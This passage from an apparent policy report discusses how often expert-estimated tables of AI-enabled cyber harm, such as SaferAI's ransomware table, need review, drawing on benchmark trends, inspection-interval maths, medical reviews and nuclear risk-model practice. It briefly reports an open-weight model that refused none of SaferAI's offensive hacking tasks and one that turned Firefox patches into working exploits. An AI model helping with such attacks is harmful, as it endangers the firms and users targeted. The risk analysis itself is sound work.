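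The error could easily be large, though. For the same ransomware scenario and the same scores, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Some of the human answers were also odd for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI progress. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI's help was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability. A review should look for such errors whether AI progress is ahead of schedule or behind it.

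### How soon models reach the harder rows

If early scores matter mainly because they bring speculative rows into use and use up the benchmark, then the number to estimate is how long models will take to get there. Log-odds make this easy, on the assumption that a score gains about the same amount of log-odds each year:

time in years = (log-odds of target score − log-odds of current score) ÷ gain in log-odds per year

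Cybench stood at 35% when the AI Digest forecasters answered. Take 80% as the target, a level at which little range is left. The log-odds of 35% are −0.62 and those of 80% are 1.39, so the score has to gain 2.01. The middle line of this table uses the survey's average ratio of 1.2:

| Pace | Gain in log-odds per year | Time from 35% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.11 | 22 months |
| 1.2 times the forecast | 1.33 | 18 months |
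| As it happened (1.9 times the forecast) | 2.14 | 11 months |

A careful user would plan on a factor of 2 and halve the forecast time. The average of 1.2 is the better guess for benchmarks in general, but a harm table depends on one or two particular benchmarks, and the four ratios ranged from 0.7 to 1.9. Cybench, the benchmark SaferAI's tables use, had the highest ratio, and nobody could have known that beforehand.

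The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. Someone who plans on 1.9 when the true value is 1.2 holds a review seven months early, but someone who makes the opposite mistake keeps using unchecked figures for seven months without knowing it.

The factor should be used only to set the dates, because it describes how fast scores rose and doesn't indicate how much harm a score implies. It is also based on a single year, and scores rise in jumps, so 11 months is only an approximate time to check.

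### Balancing the cost of repeats against the cost of a stale table

A table can also fail when scores haven't changed, for instance because ransom payments halve or a new study changes experts' minds. The interval then has to be chosen without knowing when the failure will come. Engineers have the same problem with equipment like standby pumps, whose failures go unnoticed until somebody inspects them. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* concerns systems of this kind. Finding the exact best interval takes a numerical search and knowledge of how failures are distributed, so engineers often use an approximation.

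For a harm table, suppose that the only way to find out whether the table is stale is to repeat the elicitation. Let c be the cost of doing so, r the number of times a year that a table goes stale, and k the loss from using a stale table for a year without knowing it. The loss might be damage that better safeguards would have prevented, or money spent on safeguards that weren't needed. If T is the interval in years, the derivation goes like this:

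1. Repeating the elicitation every T years costs c/T a year.
2. If the table is equally likely to go stale at any moment between two elicitations, then it stays stale and unnoticed for T/2 on average. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for undetected equipment failures.
3. The table goes stale r times a year, and each time costs k × T/2, so the yearly loss is rkT/2.
4. The total, c/T + rkT/2, is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where c/T² = rk/2.

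Solving for T gives

T = √(2c/(rk))

SaferAI's ransomware elicitation cost about $10,000. If tables go stale once a year on average and k is $80,000, then T = √(20,000/80,000) = 0.5 years.

The approximation slightly overstates the loss, because a table that is already stale can't go stale again before the next elicitation. Allowing for that, with staleness arriving at random at a constant rate, the best interval satisfies (1 + rT)e^(−rT) = 1 − cr/k, which gives about 0.6 years. The fuller calculation also shows how much it matters to get the interval right:

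| Interval | Elicitations, per year | Expected loss from staleness, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $40,000 | $9,000 | $49,000 |
| 6 months | $20,000 | $17,000 | $37,000 |
| 12 months | $10,000 | $29,000 | $39,000 |
| 24 months | $5,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 |

Any maximum age between six months and a year works nearly as well as any other in that range, so an organiser who finds a yearly date easier to keep loses little by choosing one.

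The figure for k is an assumption and could be far too low. It is less than 0.1% of the ransomware study's baseline damage of roughly $102 million a year. If decisions based on a stale table raised that damage by 1%, k would be about $1 million and T about seven weeks, which is shorter than the eight weeks the elicitation itself took. The main safeguard would then have to be cheaper checks rather than scheduled repeats of the whole procedure.

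The rate r is also uncertain, but errors in it matter less because the best interval depends on its square root. If tables go out of date twice as often as assumed, the best interval shrinks by a factor of only 1.4, from six months to a little over four. So if faster AI progress doubled r, the table's maximum age should be cut by less than half. The time until models reach a given row does halve when the pace of progress doubles, so that deadline needs its own calculation.

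Triggers change the answer more. If they catch three quarters of all staleness as it happens, only a quarter is left for the scheduled date to catch, so r falls to 0.25 and T doubles to one year. On the approximate formula, the yearly cost falls from $40,000 to about $27,500, including $7,500 for the elicitations that the triggers set off. The triggers would still save money if they also set off one needless elicitation a year. Real triggers may catch less than three quarters, though, because slow drift does not set them off.

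### Estimating the rate from data: medical reviews

The value of r above was a guess, and nobody has followed enough harm tables to replace it with a measurement. Medical researchers have measured the same thing for systematic reviews, which pool the results of all trials of a treatment and go out of date as new trials appear.

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, took 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for the first sign that each needed updating. Under their set definitions, a sign could be a change in the statistical significance of a main result, a change of at least 50% in its size, or new information that would affect doctors' decisions, such as a newly discovered harm. In Shojania's appendix on the criteria (2007), for example, a new trial counts as pivotal if it is at least three times as large as the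 largest earlier one or appeared in one of five leading journals.

They then used survival analysis to estimate how long a review lasts before its first sign of being out of date. They counted reviews that showed no sign by the end of the study as lasting at least until then, because leaving out these longer-lived reviews would make the typical lifetime look too short. Signs appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median survival was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6).

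If reviews went out of date at a constant rate, a median of 5.5 years would mean a rate of ln 2 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.13 a year. That rate predicts that 12% of reviews would be out of date within one year of publication and 22% within two. The actual figures were 15% and 23%, so a constant rate fits fairly well except at the very start, where it can't account for the 7% that were already out of date when published.

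Those failures appear early partly because they were timed from publication. Only 4% of the reviews went out of date within a year of the end of the search for trials, and 11% within two years. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median gap of eight months between the last search and publication in a sample of 300 reviews. This supports counting a harm table's age from the experts' final estimates rather than from publication.

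The median is also too long for a maximum age, because half of the reviews are out of date by then. To keep that share to one in ten, the limit would have to be just under two years from the search.

Reviews on heart disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the rest, and those whose original trials had disagreed did so at 2.15 times the rate, although both figures have wide confidence intervals. According to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*, the median time before a review goes out of date may be just under three years in fields where researchers publish a lot. By analogy, a harm table whose experts were badly split, like the two groups in SaferAI's pilot, may have a shorter life than one whose experts agreed. This is a conjecture that records could test.

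The medical evidence also suggests that reviews can be updated too often. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that only 3% to 9% of updates to reviews by Cochrane, an international network, changed the results and conclusions. It questions Cochrane's policy of updating every two years. This can be consistent with 23% of reviews being out of date within two years, because a 50% change in the size of an effect often leaves the conclusion unchanged. A review's measured lifetime therefore depends largely on what counts as out of date.

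The definition of a stale harm table should depend on the decisions people make with it. A table might count as stale when a new panel's median would move a figure across a threshold at which a company or regulator acts, or would change it by more than a factor of two. Once organisers settle on a definition, they could keep a shared register of when each table's experts answered, when the first sign of staleness appeared, and which tables had shown none so far.

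Such a register would be useful after only a few failures. Suppose it recorded five failures in five table-years of use. The estimate of r would be 1 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.3. With c and k as before, the approximate formula would then put the best time between elicitations at roughly four to ten and a half months. Five failures would leave the rate uncertain, but they would be enough to rule out eliciting every month or every two years.

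Until then, r = 1 implies that half of all tables are stale within about eight months, and that tables age eight times as fast as medical reviews. The eight-month figure is roughly in line with SaferAI's twelve-month horizon and with Murray and colleagues' warning that cybercrime data more than a year old may not reflect the current situation.

### One date for the table or separate dates by row

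So far the table has had a single expiry date. This is simple, and users can't get it wrong, but it ignores differences between rows. Rows for existing models go out of date mostly because the world changes. Errors in rows for hypothetical models matter little until a real model matches the description, because hardly anyone uses those rows for current decisions. Once such a model arrives, they become the most important rows in the table and the least tested. With a single date, either the rows for existing models expire unnecessarily early or the rows for hypothetical models stay in force too long.

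Medicine offers a precedent for separate judgements. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* describes a 2009 check of 11 reviews from a US government programme. The assessors judged how out of date each conclusion was, then gave each review as a whole a priority for updating.

Rows can have different expiry dates without being elicited separately, and splitting the work saves little. Suppose that speculative rows now coming into use account for nine tenths of the expected loss in the example above, and that each half of the table costs $5,000 to redo. It is then best to redo the observed rows about every 13 months and the speculative ones about every four and a half. The total yearly cost falls from $40,000 to about $36,000. But most of the effort in an elicitation goes into finding and briefing experts, and organisers would have to do that for both halves.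 If each half cost more than $6,250, splitting the work would save nothing.

Redoing only some rows can also make the table inconsistent. Estimated risk should never fall as models get stronger, and in the ransomware study the human experts' estimates of total risk rose with every step in difficulty. Murray and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once. A new panel that saw only the hard tasks might give a lower figure for the 34th puzzle than the old panel gave for the 24th.

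It is better to give the rows separate expiry dates but redo the whole table whenever the organisers repeat the elicitation. Between elicitations, the dates determine which rows people may use. If the speculative rows expire, the observed ones remain valid, and people will still use them. Murray and colleagues advise recording both the best openly available models and the best closed ones when comparing risk estimates with attack statistics, because the two suit different uses. A criminal group running a downloaded model may be several rows behind the frontier.

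In a table like SaferAI's, the observed rows could stay valid for twelve months after the experts' final estimates if good triggers are in place, and for about seven months if not. A speculative row should have the same limit, or half the time forecasters expect a model to take to reach it, whichever is shorter. If a model reaches that row before the limit expires, the row's figure immediately becomes provisional. Until someone reviews the figure against the real model, a cautious user would take the upper end of the experts' range.

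## Choosing events that force an earlier review

A single model release can make a table of probabilities outdated months before its review date. On one test of keeping track of long texts, the best score was under 40% until Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 80%, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Organisers can't set review dates to match such jumps, but they can decide in advance how to respond to them.

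### What to write into a trigger

A usable trigger includes a quantity, a threshold, someone who measures the quantity on a stated schedule, and the action that follows. "A major advance in AI hacking" has none of these, and reasonable people could argue for months about whether it had happened. A workable version is: "The organiser checks Cybench scores on the first of each month and whenever a leading developer releases a model. If any model solves 32 of the 40 tasks on a single attempt, the organiser starts recruiting experts within a week."

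Most triggers should start only a review, since the table may not need changing. A benchmark nearing saturation should instead lead straight to a new elicitation on a harder benchmark, because a review can't add rows for models too strong for the current one.

### The benchmark trigger

The new table should be ready before the old benchmark stops being informative. For a test of 40 tasks, a score of 90% is a reasonable limit, because its standard error is nearly 5 points and a perfect score would be only about two standard errors higher. A larger test could stay in use a little longer.

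#### The effective ceiling

The limit should be 90% of the highest score a model can actually get. If faulty tests make a share b of the tasks impossible to pass, that maximum is c = 1 − b. A score s is then a fraction s/c of the maximum, and the log-odds become ln(s/(c − s)).

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, shows how much faulty tasks can lower a benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16.4% of the benchmark, which puts the effective ceiling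 at 83.6%. OpenAI didn't need to audit the other 362 tasks to estimate this ceiling, because o3 had solved them consistently.

The best score at the end of 2025, 80.9%, was therefore about 97% of the 83.6% ceiling. The best score a year earlier was 71.7%, so the gain in log-odds was 0.5 if measured against a ceiling of 100%, but 1.6 if measured against 83.6%. Much of the apparent slowdown on this benchmark may have come from its faulty tasks.

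The ceiling is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an error rate of 5% to 10%, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%. In its analysis of the forecasting survey, Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point, which should be impossible if the ceiling is 83.6%. One explanation is that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors thought almost impossible, and in one case the model's written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes.

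SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, had the same trouble. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, which implies a ceiling of about 70%, yet the top score was 80.3%. This is partly because some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete repairs pass, so they don't lower the ceiling. Counting only the other broken tasks puts the ceiling at 75% to 77%, which is still below the top score. A score above the estimated ceiling means that the estimate is wrong or that models are passing tasks they shouldn't, and the organiser should check the benchmark in either case.

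Even carefully made tests can contain errors that go unnoticed for a long time. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

The scoring rule alone can cap a model's Cybench score. If untested puzzles count as failures, as they did for SaferAI, a model tested on 37 of the 42 puzzles can't score above 88%, so a trigger set at a raw score of 90% would never go off.

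#### Which score counts

Any model's score can set off the benchmark trigger, but users should choose their row by the best model that attackers can get. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November 2026, introduced a stronger model for finding security flaws and offered it to vetted customers. Most criminals can't use that model, so it shouldn't determine which row describes today's risk. But public models may soon have similar abilities, so an organiser who needs eight weeks for an elicitation should count its score towards the trigger. Both points also apply to scores that testers obtain with a model's safeguards switched off.

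The number of attempts per task should match what the experts assumed. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on one attempt has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, and 83% in five. SaferAI's experts pictured a model that succeeds nine times out of ten, so their table should be used with the average success rate of single attempts.

It is harder to decide how to treat changes in a model's tools. Switching the software around a model can change its SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points, according to The Decoder's report on work by Epoch AI. A rise from 70% to 81% is 0.6 in log-odds, more than three months of progress at Cybench's 2025 pace. If criminals can get the better software too, the rise is real and should count. The organiser should therefore use one fixed set-up to measure the trend, but let the best credible result from any set-up start the process.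 Anyone who publishes a score should also state the benchmark version and the number of tasks used. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while GPT-5's developers used 477.

Developers' own figures are usable on simple tests. When Epoch AI reran models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8%, compared with the 86.4% Google reported, and Mistral Large scored 51.3%, compared with the 48.6% Mistral reported. Both differences were within the margin of error. Developers have more choice over the set-up when a test has models act as agents. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the results published in early September, taken at face value, would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a better coding agent than GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind, and that developers disclose too little about their set-ups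 to allow comparison. A government tester would be a better source for a cyber table if it publishes often enough.

#### When to start the elicitation

Suppose the limit is 90% of the effective ceiling, the score gains 2.1 log-odds a year, as Cybench's did in 2025, and the elicitation takes eight weeks:

1. The log-odds of 90% are ln 9 = 2.197.
2. In eight weeks the score gains 2.1 × 8/52 = 0.323.
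3. The elicitation must start at 2.197 − 0.323 = 1.874, which is a score of about 87%.

This would be enough if scores rose smoothly, but they stand still between releases. A model at 86% would not set off the trigger, and the next release could go straight past 90%. So the organiser should also allow for one release that carries a quarter of a year's progress:

4. That release adds 2.1 × 0.25 = 0.525.
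5. The start moves down to 1.874 − 0.525 = 1.349, or about 79%.

In the worst case this covers, the best model scores just under 79%, the next one scores 87%, and the score reaches 90% as the experts finish. Infrequent checks use up some of the margin, so if the organiser checks only once a month, the threshold has to drop to about 76%.

All of these are fractions of the ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, 79% of the ceiling is a raw score of about 66% with OpenAI's ceiling, or 71% to 75% with Epoch AI's. On Cybench, 79% is a raw score of 70% if five missing puzzles count as failures.

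The pace of 2.1 comes from one benchmark in one year. Others have been faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly on which the top score went from 28% to 80% in ten months, a pace of 2.8 log-odds a year. On SWE-Bench Pro it went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a pace of 3.9. The lowest pace in this table, 1.3, is the one that the AI Digest survey's average would have implied for Cybench:

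| Log-odds per year | No allowance for releases | Release every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 88% | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| 2.1 | 87% | 85% | 79% | 70% |
| 2.8 | 85% | 82% | 74% | 59% |
| 3.9 | 83% | 78% | 65% | 41% |

For a given pace, frequent releases are helpful because each one carries less progress and the organiser can anticipate it. Releases were frequent in late 2026, when GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 both came out in the week before 5 September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of capability, and Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1. By 11 November Fable 5.2 had set a new record. The industry was producing a new leading model about every month, and the two versions of Fable were less than ten weeks apart. With a ten-week gap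 and a pace of 2.1, the elicitation should start at about 81%. A three-month gap is still the safer assumption, since the benchmark may not be run on every new model.

Some releases also raise scores more than others, and no reasonable threshold allows for the largest jumps. The jump from under 40% to 80% on the long-text test was at least 1.8 log-odds, or ten months of progress at Cybench's pace. To guard against another like it, an organiser would have to start the new elicitation when the score reaches 52%, with much of the benchmark still unused. It makes more sense to accept the risk and state in the table that the top row gives only a minimum if a release passes the limit before the new elicitation is finished.

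#### How fast benchmarks run out

The short lifetimes of recent benchmarks suggest that organisers should choose the next one when they publish the table. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it eighteen months later. It then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

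*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that hacking tests are also becoming too easy for AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest of these in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. A test that goes from no successes to nothing but successes gives no warning, so a harm table needs one with intermediate steps, such as The Last Ones, which has 32.

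Akhtar and colleagues offer a formal index of saturation, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. They call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The cut-off depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate noise. They use the square root of the number of tasks, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. A 500-task benchmark with scores around 80% then counts as saturated if the top five models are within about 7 points of each other. With the full number of tasks, they would have to be within 1.5 points. When the researchers used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, though their ranking changed little. The index is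 therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding when one is saturated.

It also measures something slightly different from what a harm table needs. If five models are tied at 50%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, the table will still work when the next model scores 70%. The fraction of the ceiling is therefore the better trigger. Akhtar and colleagues also advise writing the rules for retiring a benchmark when designing it, and this applies to tables too. Their finding that private test sets fared no better than public ones is weaker, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

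### Other events worth a trigger

#### A score far above forecast

The organiser can record a forecast with the table and compare the actual gain in log-odds with the forecast gain. In 2025, a threshold of 1.5 times the forecast would have picked out only Cybench among the four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. The trigger can go off while scores are still far from the ceiling. For example, on a general measure, Epoch AI's index, Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. When the trigger goes off, the organiser should recalculate the dates by which models will reach the harder rows, without changing the experts' figures.

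#### A speculative row coming into use

This event gives experts a real model to check their figures against, and it is easy to recognise if the table includes a rule for matching scores to rows. But it leaves no time to prepare, and a much more capable release can skip a row. It is better to begin the review of each speculative row when a model reaches the row below. The top two rows of SaferAI's ransomware table, for the 34th and 38th puzzles, are 0.8 log-odds apart, a gap that models improving by 2.1 log-odds a year would cross in less than five months.

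#### An open-weight model reaching a row

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. This trigger marks when a capability becomes available to nearly every criminal group, and it often comes with advance notice. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber ability. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

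How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps in April from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

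When a closed model reaches a row, the organiser should schedule a review for four months later, the short end of AISI's range. If the weights are released sooner, that should trigger the review immediately. A model's scores may be announced before its weights are released. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai published results for GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights to finish safety work. Anyone following the announcement therefore had time to prepare.

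The review should consider a model's refusals and price as well as its score. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's own test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Lower prices may mean that a table assuming 200 attempts a year per criminal group needs a new figure, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

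#### A trial of real-world uplift

Benchmarks can't show how much a model helps someone do real work. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected many AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Unlike human developers, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat this result as a fixed limit on them. A trial of whether AI helps people carry out an attack would be even more directly relevant to a harm table.

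A reasonable threshold is a result outside the range that most experts gave for the corresponding row. This works only if the researchers also report the model's benchmark score, because otherwise nobody can tell which row the result belongs to. A finding of little or no help should count as much as one of great help. Trials are slow and rare, and the tested model is often out of date by the time the results appear, so a lack of new trials is no reason to trust the table.

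#### A serious incident

Attacks can reveal uses of AI that no expert considered, but they are hard to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an example from October 2026: a run of critical software flaws that people were calling "Black October", followed by reports that hackers might have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert cautions that cryptocurrency firms have a long history of thefts, so another theft is a poor guide to whether new flaws are causing new harm.

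How much an incident matters depends on the probability the table gave it. SaferAI's baseline implies about 128 successful ransomware attacks a year of the kind it describes, so one more is not evidence that the estimate is too low. An epidemic that a table put at 0.3% a year would be very strong evidence that it is. For common harms, the trigger should be an unusual method or an unusually large loss. It shouldn't require proof that the attackers used AI, since investigators may take months to find out, or may never find out.

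#### A change in defences

Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even a firm that installs every update promptly is less safe than it was, even if no benchmark score has changed.

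The trigger has to refer to the defences the organisers recorded with the table. For example, they could note how long a typical firm takes to install an important update and reopen the estimates if a named annual survey shows that time halving or doubling. The trigger should cover improvements in defences as well as declines, because defenders use AI too. It will miss changes in any defence the organisers didn't record.

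#### A contaminated benchmark

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or of the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

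Contamination makes scores too high, so users read a row too far down the table and overestimate the risk. The experts' figures may still be sound, so the first step is to find a better score. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. If the two scores point to different rows, the organiser should use the cleaner score and start a review.

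An organiser can also rely on an outside verdict, which avoids arguments about how much contamination is too much. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks and labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Of its latest eight reviews in October 2026, one benchmark passed, three were flawed and four had too little disclosed information for a verdict. A new "Flawed" label is a clear trigger, but many benchmarks will never get a review.

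### How triggers fail

A benchmark trigger can't go off if nobody publishes a score. A company may withhold a high hacking score or stop reporting a test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. When no new results are published for leading models, the organiser should assume that the score is still rising. If the last score was 70%, for example, a rise of 2.1 log-odds a year would take it past 79% after about three months, and the trigger would then go off without a measurement. This rule also gives the organiser a reason to pay for a test, which may be cheaper than an unnecessary elicitation.

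Thresholds can also change after they are set. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework. The AI Digest survey had asked whether the risk level for persuasion would rise, so its organisers had to leave the question unresolved. A harm table can have the same problem even if everyone acts in good faith, because an organiser who would have to find $10,000 and nine experts has a motive to dismiss a score of 80% as a fluke. It helps to publish the thresholds with the table, to apply any change only to the next table, and to have someone who doesn't pay for the elicitation decide whether a trigger has been met. If the benchmark itself changes, testers should run some of the same models on both versions so that the organiser can convert the threshold.

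False alarms are common on small tests. A model with a true success rate of 70% would solve at least 32 of 40 equally hard tasks in about one run out of nine. With five such models, there is a 44% chance that at least one would reach the threshold by luck. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the noise somewhat smaller. Requiring two successful runs in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms, but about two times out of three it would also reject a model whose true rate is 80%. Averaging many runs is better. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the standard error. Until someone has done the extra runs, a single high score should be enough for the organiser to contact experts, which takes little effort, but not to commission the elicitation.

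Slow changes are harder to catch because each may stay below its own threshold. If the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the cost of each success all rise by 20%, annual damage in SaferAI's model doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), but a trigger set to go off when any one of them doubles would miss it. The organiser should therefore run the whole model with the latest figures every quarter and set a threshold on the total. The table's maximum age is the only protection against changes that nobody measures.

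## Reviewing before repeating the elicitation: nuclear practice

When a trigger goes off or a row reaches its maximum age, the organiser must check whether the experts' figures still hold, preferably without spending another eight weeks and $10,000 on a full elicitation. Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. They update their power plant models partly from equipment records. Their earthquake studies, like harm tables, depend on expert judgement, so they follow a written procedure in which they do a small study first and repeat the large one only if the small one shows that this is needed.

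### Keeping a plant's risk model current

A PRA starts from events that can disrupt a plant, such as a burst pipe or a power failure. Analysts work out which equipment failures and human errors would turn each event into an accident and combine their probabilities, much as SaferAI multiplied the probabilities of the steps in a ransomware attack. A level 1 PRA estimates the frequency of damage to the reactor core. Level 2 adds releases of radioactive material, and level 3 adds the harm to people. Many countries call this kind of model a probabilistic safety assessment, or PSA.

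A nuclear plant changes after analysts assess its risks. Engineers replace pumps, managers rewrite emergency procedures, and each year of operation adds data on equipment failures. Staff update a living probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to reflect these changes and new data, so that they can use it for current decisions. *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update* (Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues, 2014) describes the living PRA at Borssele in the Netherlands, which has covered all three levels since 1995. Staff use it daily, for example to work out how much the risk of core damage rises while a component is out of service.

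US rules distinguish between maintaining a PRA and upgrading it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Analysis requirements*, which took their present form in March 2026, operators maintain a PRA when they update it for plant modifications, changed procedures or new performance data. They upgrade it when they change its scope or adopt new methods. For a ransomware table, maintenance could mean entering this year's average ransom payment, while moving to a harder benchmark or adding a new kind of attack would be an upgrade.

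The other relevant rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of records, making of reports* and applies to plants with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The two rules set fixed intervals for different work:

| Rule | Maintenance | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.71(h)(2), combined licences | Required, with no stated interval | Every four years |
| 10 CFR 53.450(c), plants under the new Part 53 | At least every five years | To accepted standards, with no stated interval |

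Under the four-year rule, each upgrade has to cover what the official PRA standards covered one year earlier, so the requirements don't change while analysts are working. A harm table needs a similar cut-off date for evidence. The same regulation requires operators to update a plant's main safety report at least every two years, and each update must reflect all changes up to six months before they file it. Much of the data behind SaferAI's baseline would have been too old under such a rule.

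Both intervals were still in force in mid-2026, but the four-year one may change. *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), an unofficial staff draft from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a revised requirement under which operators would finish an upgrade within five years of first loading fuel or of NRC endorsing a new standard. This would replace a recurring date with a trigger and a deadline. If nobody issued a new standard, no further upgrade would fall due. In February 2026, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) still listed the rulemaking for this change without a publication date. NRC has since proposed a much broader overhaul of its reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, whose summary of major provisions includes no change to either interval.

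### What sets off an unscheduled update

A plant can change a lot in four years. Eskom's *PSA Updating and Maintenance* (2021), the procedure for the Koeberg plant in South Africa, sets a numerical threshold for acting early. Analysts screen every change to the plant or its operating procedures as it happens, and review the plant's problem reports every six months. They first decide only whether an item could affect the PRA. If it could, they record it in a database and assess it further.

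Eskom must update and reissue the PRA once changes not yet included would together shift the core damage frequency by one in a million per reactor-year, or the large early release frequency by one in ten million. The manager can order an update sooner, and Eskom must reissue the PRA at least every ten years.

Because the threshold applies to the sum, it also catches slow drift. For a harm table, an organiser could keep a similar record between the quarterly runs of the whole model. If the model multiplies its inputs, the organiser can enter each change as the natural logarithm of the new value divided by the old, then add the entries. Suppose attempts per group rise by 30%, the chance of success by 25% and the cost of each success by 30%. The entries are 0.26, 0.22 and 0.26, and they total about 0.75, which is more than the 0.69 that corresponds to a doubling of damage.

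But a running total can hide changes that cancel out. If the number of criminal groups doubles while the average cost of an attack halves, the total stays the same even though two of the table's assumptions have failed. The organiser should therefore check the individual entries as well as the total.

When Eskom's analysts reissue the PRA, they also have to check everything that depends on it, such as the list of the plant's most important components and the inspection programme. Harm tables need the same check, because a company that copied a probability into its safety policy a year ago won't notice that the table has changed unless somebody kept a list of the table's users.

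Borssele relies more on its staff to notice when the model doesn't match reality, and anyone at the plant can log a mismatch. The PRA team makes a major update when results or insights change significantly, or when a licence application needs one, and treats all other updates as minor. Minor updates take less work mainly because the team doesn't rewrite all the results chapters.

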